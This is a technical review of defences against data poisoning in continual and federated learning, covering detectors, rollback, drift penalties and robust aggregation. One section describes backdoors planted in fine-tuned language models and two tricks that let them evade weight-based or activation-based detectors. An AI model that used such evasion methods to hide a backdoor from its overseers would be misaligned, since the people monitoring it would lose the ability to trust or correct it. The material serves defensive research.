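If 1% of tasks are poisoned instead of 8%, the detector that catches 80% of them is right in only about 27% of its alarms, even with the same false alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about detecting intrusions on computer networks. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits such a detector more than anything else. For the accuracy test, a 5% false alarm rate would give about 50 false alarms in 1,000 tasks, and at most ten correct ones if 1% of the tasks are poisoned.

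### Restoring a checkpoint

When a task sets off the alarm, Pawlak and colleagues restore a checkpoint, a copy of the weights they saved before that task, and go on to the next one. This removes the poison completely, because the restored model never trained on it, and the defender doesn't have to work out which examples were bad.

The alternative is to repair the trained model with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining from scratch. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, assumed that the defender had already identified the poisoned examples. Even so, results varied widely. With 5,000 mislabeled images in CIFAR-10, one method failed to preserve test accuracy, while two others preserved it but left the model fitting the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Keeping a checkpoint is far more reliable and requires only enough storage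 for one more copy of the model.

A rollback has to restore everything the learner carries from one task to the next. EWC, for example, keeps a record of how much each parameter matters, and a poisoned task corrupts that record too. A defender who restores the weights but not the record would protect the wrong parameters during the next task.

Detection also has to happen early. If the defender discovers the poison three tasks later, restoring the checkpoint from before the poisoning also discards what the model learned from those three tasks, and their data may no longer be available for retraining. Keeping several checkpoints doesn't prevent this loss, but it lets the defender choose whether to accept it. The delayed attack of Kang and colleagues causes the same problem.

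The harm from a false alarm depends on what the discarded task contained. If every task brings more pictures of the same classes, losing 2% of them hardly matters. But if the discarded task was the only source of deer and dogs, the model never learns those classes. *SacFL* avoids this outcome by continuing to train under a penalty. It also tests after one epoch, when there is little to undo, since the server can leave the client's encoder out of the average. The detector of Pawlak and colleagues runs after the full training, which wastes more training when the alarm is right but gives slow-building damage time to show.

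### Attacks that leave no guarantee

A detector can also fail because the data contain nothing for it to find. Hu and Duan make this precise by treating poisoning as a game that attacker and defender play afresh at every task. The defender trains by the rule

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\;\Big[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big].$$

The first term, $L_t(w)$, is the average loss on the new task's examples. The second penalises movement away from the previous parameters $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. The defender chooses $H_t$. An infinitely large $H_t$ freezes the model, so rejecting a task is the extreme case of this choice. The attacker chooses how to perturb the data within the budget $M$.

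The attacker tries to maximise the excess risk, which is how much worse the model does over all tasks so far than the best single model could. The defender tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum. A defence counts as successful if the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

The outcome depends on the number of poisoned tasks and on the size and pattern of the perturbations. "Unbounded" means the budget per task grows at least in proportion to $T$.

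| Tasks poisoned | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Shift | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Shift or noise | Converges if the defender compares consecutive tasks |
| A constant share | Bounded | Noise | Converges, faster with a regulariser designed for it |

The proof of the first row needs only one parameter. Suppose the model is estimating a temperature whose true value $w^*$ is 20 degrees, and the attacker adds $\Delta=2$ to the readings in every task. After each task, the model keeps a share $c_t$ of its old value and takes the rest from the new data. Its average error after $T$ tasks is then

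$$m_T=\Delta+(w_0-w^*-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t ,$$

where $w_0$ is its starting value. If the defender makes the model so rigid that the product never approaches zero, part of the starting error stays forever, even with no attacker. If the product does go to zero, the error goes to $\Delta$ and the model settles on 22. The choice of $H_t$ can't help, because readings of a 20-degree room with 2 degrees added are identical to honest readings of a 22-degree room.

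Averaging $T$ values that each have zero-mean noise of variance $M$ leaves a variance of at least $M/T$. If $M$ grows in proportion to $T$, this bound does not shrink as $T$ increases.

The theorem shows only that some cases of frequent poisoning are hopeless for learners of this kind. In the case that proves it, the attacker poisons every task and the learner has no trusted data. An attacker who poisons every tenth task also counts as frequent under the definition, but leaves nine clean tasks in ten for comparison. A single thermometer reading known to be genuine would expose the attacker, and proxy data serve the same purpose for a classifier. So the theorem doesn't make the accuracy test futile and, if anything, is a reason to keep some trusted examples.

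### Comparing two updates in a row

When the attacker poisons only a few tasks, rejecting them should work if the defender can identify them. The most obvious signal, the size of the update $\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert$, is ambiguous because a large update may come from a poisoned task corrupting a good model or from a benign task repairing a corrupted one. Rejecting the benign task would leave the damage in place.

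Hu and Duan resolve this with task-to-task verification, which combines the last two updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. With a single parameter the calculation is short. Let $u_t$ be the value that fits task $t$'s data best, whether or not they are poisoned. Training moves the model a fraction $a_t$ of the way towards it, so the update is $\Delta_t=w_t-w_{t-1}=a_t(u_t-w_{t-1})$. Their score then reduces to

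$$d_t=\left|\frac{\Delta_t}{a_t}-\left(\frac{1}{a_{t-1}}-1\right)\Delta_{t-1}\right|=|u_t-u_{t-1}| .$$

The defender never observes $u_t$ directly, but can work out from the two updates how far apart the two tasks were pulling. Take honest data whose best fit is always 10, and let training move the model halfway each time:

| Situation | Model before the two tasks | Best fits of the two tasks | Two updates | Score |
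|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks repair a corrupted model | 50 | 10, 10 | −20, −10 | 0 |
| The second task is poisoned | 10 | 10, −10 | 0, −10 | 20 |

The latest update is −10 in both rows, but the score separates them.

With many parameters, two datasets may constrain different combinations of them, so the score compares the tasks only in directions that both constrain. This requires the Hessian of each task's loss, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Its size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it is too large to store for a network with millions. In practice, researchers keep only the diagonal, as Hu and Duan do in their experiments. The Hessian also depends on the task's data, which a federated server doesn't have, so the server would have to trust the values the client reports.

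A high score indicates that the two tasks conflict, but the defender can't tell from it which one is poisoned. The published algorithm therefore discards both and restores the model from before the pair. Discarding both helps when the model has many parameters, because an attacker can hide the perturbation in task $t-1$ in a direction that task $t-2$ didn't constrain, and only task $t$ may expose it. With one parameter it looks overcautious, since a poisoned task $t-1$ should already have conflicted with task $t-2$. For most attacks that the defender catches, the algorithm also discards one honest task.

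An attacker can stay below the alarm by making each perturbation small, and the error bound covers this case. If the alarm threshold is high enough that the chance of any false alarm in the whole sequence is at most $\epsilon$, the final excess risk is of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T},$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks. The threshold lets through perturbations whose squared size is up to about $T/\epsilon$. The final model is roughly an average over $T$ tasks, so each one counts for about $1/T$. Undetected attacks that all push in the same direction add up to $K$ times the error of one, and the risk depends on the square of the error. This gives $K^2\cdot(T/\epsilon)/T^2$, which is the bound. Ten times as many tasks with the same number of attacks means a tenth of the risk, while twice as many attacks means four times the risk.

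The assumptions are strong. The model is a linear regression, the attacker changes only labels, and every task has the same true parameters. Together, the tasks must also contain enough information about every parameter. Shared parameters are the hardest condition to meet in continual learning, where tasks are supposed to differ, such as classifying birds and cats and then deer and dogs. If the true parameters change between tasks, both that change and any poisoning affect the score, so a lasting benign change, such as a new camera, could cause a false alarm.

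The threshold in the proof is also very loose. For 100 tasks and $\epsilon=0.05$, it is about 45 times the typical score of a benign pair, because it has to hold for any distribution of noise. Hu and Duan prove that a much lower threshold suffices if extreme noise is rare enough.

### An accuracy curve that stayed level

In their experiments they used a simpler rule, raising the alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the mean of the previous five scores. They shuffled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and split them into 100 tasks of 500 images. A large, frozen pre-trained network turned each image into 768 features, and they trained only a linear classifier on these features. They poisoned ten of the tasks by adding 10 to every feature of every training image.

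The score peaked at each attack, and the defender detected all ten. Accuracy on the clean test images looked stable throughout. When the defender discarded the flagged tasks, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks, whereas EWC without the defence learned more slowly. The detector also found every attack on a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, although accuracy was less stable there. They don't state a false alarm rate for either experiment.

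This was a favourable test. Random slices of one dataset are about as similar as tasks can be, so benign scores should be low and steady. The attack was large and crude. It added 10 to the features that a network computes from photographs, which someone who supplies only the photographs can't do. Because the attack changed the features instead of the labels, the theorem doesn't cover it.

Still, the flat accuracy curve shows the risk of monitoring accuracy alone. Each task gave the linear classifier only about forty small training steps, so one poisoned task probably couldn't move it far enough to change many predictions. The harm builds up over repeated poisoned tasks, and the defender may have accepted several before accuracy falls behind. An alarm based on the model's update can go off at the first poisoned task.

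The decoder test in *SacFL* would not necessarily have failed in the same way. Hu and Duan's curve shows the current classifier's accuracy on all hundred classes, not the accuracy of saved decoders on their own tasks. In the CIFAR-100 experiment the encoder never changed, so an old decoder attached to it would produce exactly the same outputs as before, and the degradation rate would be zero. That would be the correct result, since all the damage was in the current classifier and a saved copy of an earlier one would still work. The CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the whole network was trained, would be a better comparison, but it has no separate earlier tasks with their own decoders.

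### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A second signal would help most with backdoors, because they can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Recent work looks for backdoors in language models after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset). The defender has the weights from before and after fine-tuning but doesn't know the trigger.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the difference between a model's weights before and after an update and extracted its top singular vectors, which are the main directions in which the update changes a layer's output. They found that these directions correspond to newly learned behaviour, and that a defender can monitor a running model for activity along them. This requires no data resembling the poisoned examples, which a defender would rarely have.

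Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, turned the difference into a one-page list of the words and word fragments that the update affects most, and gave it to a language model with a description of what the update was meant to do. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. Its false alarm rate of 2.2% is the same as Pawlak and colleagues' one in 45, but the confidence interval is much narrower, at roughly 1% to 4.5%. If 8% of the updates in a stream were poisoned, about 77% of its alarms would be right.

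The method is much less general than one would expect from these numbers. It found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. It also found none of 48 that the attacker had planted through LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices instead of changing all its weights. When the reviewer instead received a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of those 48. Bulut didn't test the method against an attacker who knows about it.

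*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested whether an attacker could evade detection. It compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs by how high each ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. A real defender wouldn't know which word to look for, so these rankings compare the methods but don't give a detection rate. The best weight-based method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. When the attacker added a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on clean inputs, the activation and output methods often no longer found the backdoor, while the weight-based ones were largely unaffected. Reordering the network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, impaired the weight-based methods and left the others largely unaffected, so no method withstood both tricks.

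The first of these tricks resembles the defence in *SacFL*, which penalises changes in the encoder's features. If poisoned training continues under such a penalty, the activations on clean images will change less, and a detector like Pawlak and colleagues' may miss the poisoning. A defender who wants to use both should run the detector before switching on the penalty, or calibrate the detector on benign tasks trained under the same penalty.

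### Combining the alarms

How much a second detector helps depends on how the defender combines the two. Suppose the accuracy test catches 80% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, and the activation detector catches 80% with its rate of one in 45. If their errors were independent, 1,000 tasks with 80 poisoned would give:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
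| Accuracy test alone | 64 | 46 | 58% |
| Activation detector alone | 64 | 20 | 76% |
| Either one | 77 | 65 | 54% |
| Both together | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The two detectors' errors won't be fully independent, because a benign task with unfamiliar images tends both to move the activations and to disturb the old decoders. Running both detectors on the same trusted tasks would show how often both are wrong at once.

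The two rules suit different responses. Holding an encoder back for review does little harm, so either alarm is reason enough. Discarding a whole task is more drastic, and the defender can reserve it for cases where both alarms go off or where the loss of accuracy exceeds what users can tolerate. For the remaining tasks, which only one detector flags, training under a penalty is a reasonable compromise.

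## Training under a penalty on representation change

The drift penalty that *SacFL* applies after an alarm comes from work on ordinary forgetting, where the new data are honest.

### Matching the old outputs

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, use the old network as a teacher for the new one. Before training on a new task, they run every new image through the network and record the probabilities that each old head assigns to its classes. The network then has to learn the new labels while still reproducing the recorded probabilities. No old images are necessary. The loss for one image and one old head is

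$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}},\qquad L_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i y'_i\log \hat y'_i ,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the new label, $y'$ holds the recorded probabilities and $\hat y'$ the current ones. Both are softened with a temperature $T$:

$$y'_i=\frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}} .$$

Li and Hoiem use $T=2$, which changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This softening gives more weight to the small probabilities, which indicate which classes the old network treats as similar. Li and Hoiem found that other ways of comparing the outputs work about as well.

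In one experiment, a network that had learned the thousand classes of ImageNet was then trained on 200 species of birds. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 50.9% with plain training, but only to 54.7% with the penalty. Its accuracy on the birds was also slightly higher with the penalty, at 57.7% compared with 57.0%.

Those runs began with a warm-up that trained only the new head. Without this warm-up, plain training lowered ImageNet accuracy to 42.5%, while training with the penalty still left it at 53.5%. This supports the suggestion, based on the results of Ramasesh and colleagues, that a client in *SacFL* should train a new decoder before updating the encoder.

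Li and Hoiem let the old heads train along with the encoder, so the encoder can rotate its features while an old head rotates to match, leaving every output the same. A defender's decoder, saved as a copy of that head before the rotation, would no longer fit the encoder's features. The defender can avoid this by freezing the old decoders while matching their outputs, or by penalising changes in the features directly.

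Freezing the decoders leaves the encoder more freedom than penalizing changes in the features. A two-class linear decoder uses only one feature direction, so 200 such decoders constrain at most 200 of the 512 directions in ResNet-18's feature space. A penalty on the features constrains all 512, including those that no old decoder uses.

### Matching the features

Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017), in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, try to protect only the features that matter. After each task, they train a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. They train it to keep the information that the old classifier needs. While the model learns the next task, they add

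$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \sigma(W F(x))-\sigma(W F^*(x))\bigr\rVert^2$$

to the loss of Li and Hoiem, where $F^*$ and $F$ are the old and current feature extractors, $W$ the autoencoder's compressing weights and $\sigma$ a squashing function. The codes have only 100 to 300 numbers, so the features can change freely in whatever way the codes don't register. One autoencoder takes up 3 MB, compared with 250 MB for the network.

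After a network trained on ImageNet had learned indoor scenes and then birds, its ImageNet accuracy was 37.5% with plain training, 53.3% with output matching alone and 54.9% with the codes as well. Accuracy on the birds was nearly the same with the last two methods. The codes therefore gave modest extra protection, adding 1.6 percentage points to the 15.8 gained from output matching.

Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, penalise changes in the direction of the whole feature vector. If $\bar f^*(x)$ and $\bar f(x)$ are the old and new features, each scaled to length 1, the penalty is

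$$1-\bar f^*(x)\cdot\bar f(x),$$

which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses. They hold the old classes' output weights fixed, which rules out the joint rotation described above. The penalty ignores changes in the length of the feature vector, but so does their classifier. A standard linear decoder with bias terms can change its answer when the features merely grow longer, so a defender using one shouldn't copy this penalty unchanged.

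*PODNet* (Douillard, Cord and colleagues, 2020) also penalises changes in the intermediate layers. Convolutional layers produce a grid of activations for each image, and matching every value in the grid leaves the network little room to learn. PODNet instead sums the activations across the grid's rows and, separately, across its columns, and penalises changes in these sums. In the experiment below, the network learned fifty CIFAR-100 classes together, then fifty more one at a time, with twenty stored images per old class. The accuracies are averages over the whole sequence.

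| What the penalty holds in place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.8% |
| Final features | 53.0% |
| Row and column sums in intermediate layers | 57.6% |
| Final features and the sums | 58.0% |
| Final features and every intermediate value | 52.3% |

Adding the sums to the penalty on the final features raised accuracy on the oldest classes by about 7 points and lowered it on the newest by 0.2. Matching every intermediate value instead raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 5 points and lowered it on the newest by 2. *SacFL* penalises only the final features, so adding the sums might help a defender, but Douillard and colleagues didn't test them on poisoned data.

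The right strength for a penalty also depends on how much the model has already learned. Hou and colleagues multiply their penalty by the square root of the ratio of new classes to old ones. Douillard and colleagues say they follow this rule, but their formula inverts the ratio. With fifty old classes and ten new ones, Hou's formula multiplies the penalty by about 0.45 and Douillard's by about 2.2. Douillard's version makes more sense for a defender, because a poisoned task can destroy more when the model already knows more.

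### Penalising changes in parameters

EWC, which several of the attacks above targeted, constrains the network's parameters instead of anything it computes. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching a spring between each parameter and its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter more. The loss is

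$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is a parameter's value after the old task. The stiffness $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. *SacFL*'s authors use a federated version of EWC as a baseline, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the stiffness:

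$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

A parameter's stiffness measures how sensitive the probability of the correct answer is to a small change in that parameter, averaged over the old task's data. If one parameter has a stiffness of 10 and another 0.1, changing the first adds a penalty a hundred times as large as changing the second by the same amount.

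The stiffness needs to vary across parameters. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every parameter the same stiffness, on tasks made from digits with shuffled pixels, the network forgot less of the old task but couldn't learn the new one properly. With the Fisher weights, it forgot less and still learned the new task. Li and Hoiem also tried equal stiffness, and found that matching outputs gave a better balance between old and new tasks. They suggest that many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in the outputs.

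Rannen Triki and colleagues object that EWC ties the network to one solution of the old task, when a more distant one might suit both tasks better. They also object that storage grows with each task if the defender keeps separate penalties. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that several quadratic penalties can be combined into one, so storage needn't grow. Even then, the learner has to store an old value and a penalty weight for every parameter, which takes about 87 MB for a 43.7 MB ResNet-18.

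EWC has an advantage against poisoning because it uses the old task's data to set the penalty on each parameter. An attacker who supplies the new images can't influence which parameters the penalty protects. *BrainWash* still succeeded against EWC, because a large enough gradient can change even heavily penalized parameters.

### The loss in *SacFL*

Zhong and colleagues combine a feature penalty with ordinary training. For a poisoned task with images $x$ and labels $y$, the client minimises

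$$L=\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(E_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\Vert\,E(x)\bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(y,D(E(x))\bigr),$$

where $E_{\text{ref}}$ is the shared encoder from the end of the last benign task, $E$ and $D$ are the client's current encoder and decoder, and CE is cross-entropy. The KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

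At $\alpha=0$ the client trains on the poisoned data with no penalty. At $\alpha=1$ the loss no longer depends on the labels, so training only pulls the encoder towards the reference, and the new decoder keeps its random initial weights because it gets no training signal. Useful values lie in between, but Zhong and colleagues don't say which one they used.

They also don't say how they turn the features into probability distributions, which affects what the penalty does. Features needn't add up to 1, as probabilities must. If the old features are (1, 1) and the new ones are (2, 2), putting them straight into the formula gives −1.39, which is lower than the value for identical features. The encoder could then lower its loss just by making its features larger.

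A common solution is to apply a softmax, which exponentiates the features and divides each by the total. But adding the same amount to every feature leaves the softmax unchanged. Suppose the features move from (1, 2) to (6, 7), and an old decoder outputs "airplane" when $z_1-2z_2+4$ is positive. Its score falls from 1 to −4, so its output changes, but the penalty stays at zero. Dividing the features by their sum has a similar flaw, because it ignores changes of scale. Anyone reproducing the method should check which normalisation the published code uses. For a new system with linear decoders, the squared distance between the old and new raw features is a safer penalty.

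The penalty keeps the encoder close to a reference, which is the encoder from the latest benign task. This prevents further damage but doesn't recover accuracy that the first task has already lost, because the first task's decoder fits the encoder from when that task was learned. The formula takes the reference from the task just before the poisoned one and assumes that task was benign. If two poisoned tasks arrive in a row, the defender has to take the reference from an earlier task, or the second poisoned task will train towards an encoder that the first one damaged.

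Storing a second encoder on a phone uses much of the memory that *SacFL* saves elsewhere. The client can instead record the reference features of its own images before training, as Li and Hoiem do with outputs. For ResNet-18, 512 features for each of 1,000 images take about 2 MB. This works only if the client trains on the same versions of the images, without random crops or flips.

Drift under such a penalty may rise before it falls. Rannen Triki and colleagues trained a network on flowers, then scenes, then birds, and during the bird training they measured how far its features for the flower images had moved from their original values. The features moved away quickly at first, when the new task's loss dominated, and the penalty later pulled them partway back. A server that repeats the accuracy test during penalised training should therefore wait a few rounds before concluding that the penalty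 has failed.

### Choosing one client's update with Krum

The penalty acts on each client's training, and when the alarm goes off, the server also changes how it combines the results. Plain averaging does not protect against a client that sends arbitrary values. If two honest clients send 1 and the server averages three updates, an attacker who wants the result to be 100 can send 298. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single such client can make any weighted sum equal any value it chooses, if every client has a nonzero weight.

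Choosing the update closest to all the others doesn't solve the problem if two attackers cooperate. One sends an extreme value that drags the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends a value at the new centre. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. With $n$ clients and at most $f$ attackers, the server gives each update $V_i$ the score

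$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N(i)$ contains its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. With fifty clients and up to ten attackers, each score adds up 38 distances. The method's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so fifty clients can include at most 23 attackers.

The guarantee also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. In *SacFL*, clients can hold different classes, so an honest client with unusual classes can look like an outlier. If a supplier's poisoned images reach most clients, most updates will be poisoned and Krum will probably choose one of them.

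Krum also discards every client's update except one. MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and practitioners tend to prefer it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. The paper measures robustness by the worst possible squared distance between the result and the honest clients' mean, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For fifty clients and ten attackers, its formulas put this ratio between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with $m=40$. The ranges overlap, but MultiKrum has the better guarantee, and it also does better in practice in the published comparisons that the paper cites. Both guarantees weaken as the honest clients' data become more varied, because the permitted error grows with the variance.

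### How much drift a decoder can tolerate

Zhong and colleagues don't derive a limit on the damage that a given amount of drift can do, but for a linear decoder the derivation is short. Let $z$ be an old image's features under the reference encoder and $z'$ its features under the new one. The decoder scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot z+b_c$. If it correctly chooses class $a$ over class $b$, the margin

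$$m=(w_a-w_b)\cdot z+b_a-b_b$$

is positive. Under the new encoder, the margin becomes

$$m'=m+(w_a-w_b)\cdot(z'-z)\;\ge\; m-\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert\,\lVert z'-z\rVert ,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The answer can't change from $a$ to $b$ as long as

$$\lVert z'-z\rVert<\frac{m}{\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}.$$

With a margin of 2 and a weight difference of norm 4, any drift below 0.5 is safe. When there are more than two classes, the limit is the smallest ratio of margin to weight-difference norm, which may not be the runner-up's. A third class with a margin of 3 but a weight difference of norm 10 would lower the limit to 0.3.

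A penalty controls average drift, so the representations of some images can move much further than others. Suppose the mean squared drift on old images is 0.04. By Markov's inequality, at most $0.04/0.5^2=16\%$ of them have drifted by 0.5 or more. If every image that the decoder used to classify correctly stays correctly classified when its representation drifts by less than 0.5, the decoder's accuracy has fallen by at most 16 percentage points.

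These are worst cases, in which the features move directly towards the wrong class. Drift of the same length in a random direction in the 512-dimensional feature space would typically change the margin by about a twentieth as much, and so do much less harm. However, an attacker can aim for the worst direction. A server that already has old images and the new encoder can measure accuracy directly instead of relying on the bound. The calculation is more useful before training, for deciding how much drift the penalty should allow.

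A similar derivation works for the outputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of outcomes. Pinsker's inequality limits it in terms of the KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)} .$$

If the KL divergence between the old and new outputs for an image is 0.02, their total variation distance is at most 0.1. The old answer's probability can then fall by at most 0.1 and any other answer's can rise by at most 0.1, so the answer can't change if it led by more than 0.2.

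This applies to output matching with the old decoders, but not to the KL term in *SacFL*, which compares features. To infer anything about the old decoder's answers from a bound on normalised features, one must also account for the decoder's weights and whatever the normalisation discards.

### Zero drift on the wrong images

Both derivations concern the drift on old images, but the penalty in *SacFL* measures drift on the new, possibly poisoned ones. It is also a cost and not a hard limit. Suppose the new task's loss falls at a rate $g$ as a feature moves, and a drift of $d$ costs $cd^2/2$. The total loss is lowest where the two pressures balance:

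$$d=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\alpha\,c}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and $c=1$, the feature moves by $g/9$. An attacker who triples $g$ triples the drift, which is zero only if $\alpha=1$ or $g=0$.

Even zero drift on the new images doesn't guarantee that the old ones are safe. Take images that consist of two numbers, and an encoder that at first returns both unchanged. The old task has an airplane at (0, 1) and an automobile at (0, −1), and its decoder looks only at the sign of the second feature. The new task's images lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Now suppose the encoder changes so that it reverses the sign of the second number:

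| Image | Task | Old features | New features | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | New | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | New | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Old | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 |
| (0, −1) | Old | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 2 |

The penalty is zero, but accuracy on the old task has fallen from 100% to 0%.

Gradient descent wouldn't produce this particular change, because the second number is always zero in the new images, so they provide no gradient for changing how the encoder uses it. But real networks have many layers that share parameters, and the problem can arise in them during ordinary training. Suppose an encoder has one feature, $z=a(px_1+x_2)$, and starts at $a=2$ and $p=0.5$. The new images have $x_2=0$, so their feature is $apx_1=x_1$. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that favours small parameters, pulls $a$ and $p$ both towards 1, since this keeps their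 product at 1 and lowers the sum of their squares from 4.25 to 2. The new images' features barely change, but the old airplane at (0, 1) has the feature $a$, which falls from 2 to about 1. If the old decoder outputs "airplane" only for features above 1.5, it now misclassifies this image.

Li and Hoiem recognised that new images may represent the old task poorly, and their results show the effect. These are accuracies on ImageNet after training on three different new tasks:

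| New task | Before | Plain training | With output matching | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 57.0% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 53% |
| Birds | 57.0% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 62% |
| Handwritten digits | 57.1% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 28% |

The penalty worked least well for the digits, which look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet. Rannen Triki and colleagues give a theoretical explanation. Output matching uses new images in place of the old ones, and how much information this loses depends on how far apart the two distributions are. If the distributions are unrelated, output matching is not guaranteed to preserve performance on the old task.

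The attacker controls the images on which the defender measures drift. If the attacker blurs them, as in the tasks of Pawlak and colleagues, the penalty would limit changes to the encoder's features for blurred images, but the earlier tasks use sharp ones. The penalty should work better against label flipping, which leaves the images unchanged. If those images resemble the ones in earlier tasks, limiting changes to their features also protects features that the old decoders use.

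### Better images for measuring drift

The most direct remedy is to keep some old images and include them in the penalty, as Hou et al. and Douillard et al. do. In the one-class-at-a-time experiment, *PODNet*'s average accuracy rose from 35.6% with five stored images per class to 58.0% with twenty and 67.6% with 200. Not all of this gain can be attributed to the penalty, because the stored images also serve as ordinary training examples. Privacy rules may forbid keeping old images, however.

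Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, make substitutes for old images by altering new ones. For each old class they keep only a prototype, the average of its features, which takes about 2 KB when there are 512 features. After the new task's images arrive, they take these steps:

1. Find the new images whose features under the old encoder are closest to the prototype.
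2. Change the pixels of each image in small steps that move its features towards the prototype.
3. Keep the images that the old model now assigns to the old class.
4. After training, run them through both encoders and average the change in features.
5. Move the prototype by that amount.

An earlier method estimated the drift from unaltered new images, giving more weight to those near the prototype, and worked poorly when few were near. The altered images are made to be near the prototype. Goswami and colleagues found that those closest to it under the old encoder also tended to be closest to the class's true position under the new one. Using altered images to correct the prototypes raised final accuracy by around 9% over existing methods on datasets of bird and car photographs.

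Goswami and colleagues use the altered images only to correct the prototypes after training. During training, their penalty matches outputs on ordinary new images. A defender could put the altered images into the penalty, which would then at least measure drift in the part of feature space that the old classes occupy. They didn't test this, and it could fail if the network learned to keep its features fixed for the altered images but not for real ones. Their method also depends on the old and new encoders remaining similar, which is less likely when an attacker is trying to change the encoder as much as possible.

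In *SacFL*, the easiest remedy is for the server to send a few hundred of the proxy images it already holds to a client whose task has set off the alarm. The client could then compute the penalty on them as well as on its own data. The server should not share the images it uses for its accuracy test, because even an honest client's encoder might then drift little on those images while drifting on others. The server can also turn the penalty into a limit by measuring drift on its private images and rejecting any encoder that drifts more than the old decoders can handle without losing too much accuracy.

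## How much damage the penalty prevents and what it costs

To test the complete defence, Zhong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST into three tasks each and poisoned the second, flipping labels in some runs and planting a backdoor in others. They then measured accuracy on the earlier tasks. For comparison, they ran Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

| Defence | Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | Label flipping, FashionMNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, FashionMNIST |
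|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SacFL* | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Krum | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.06 |
| Median | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |

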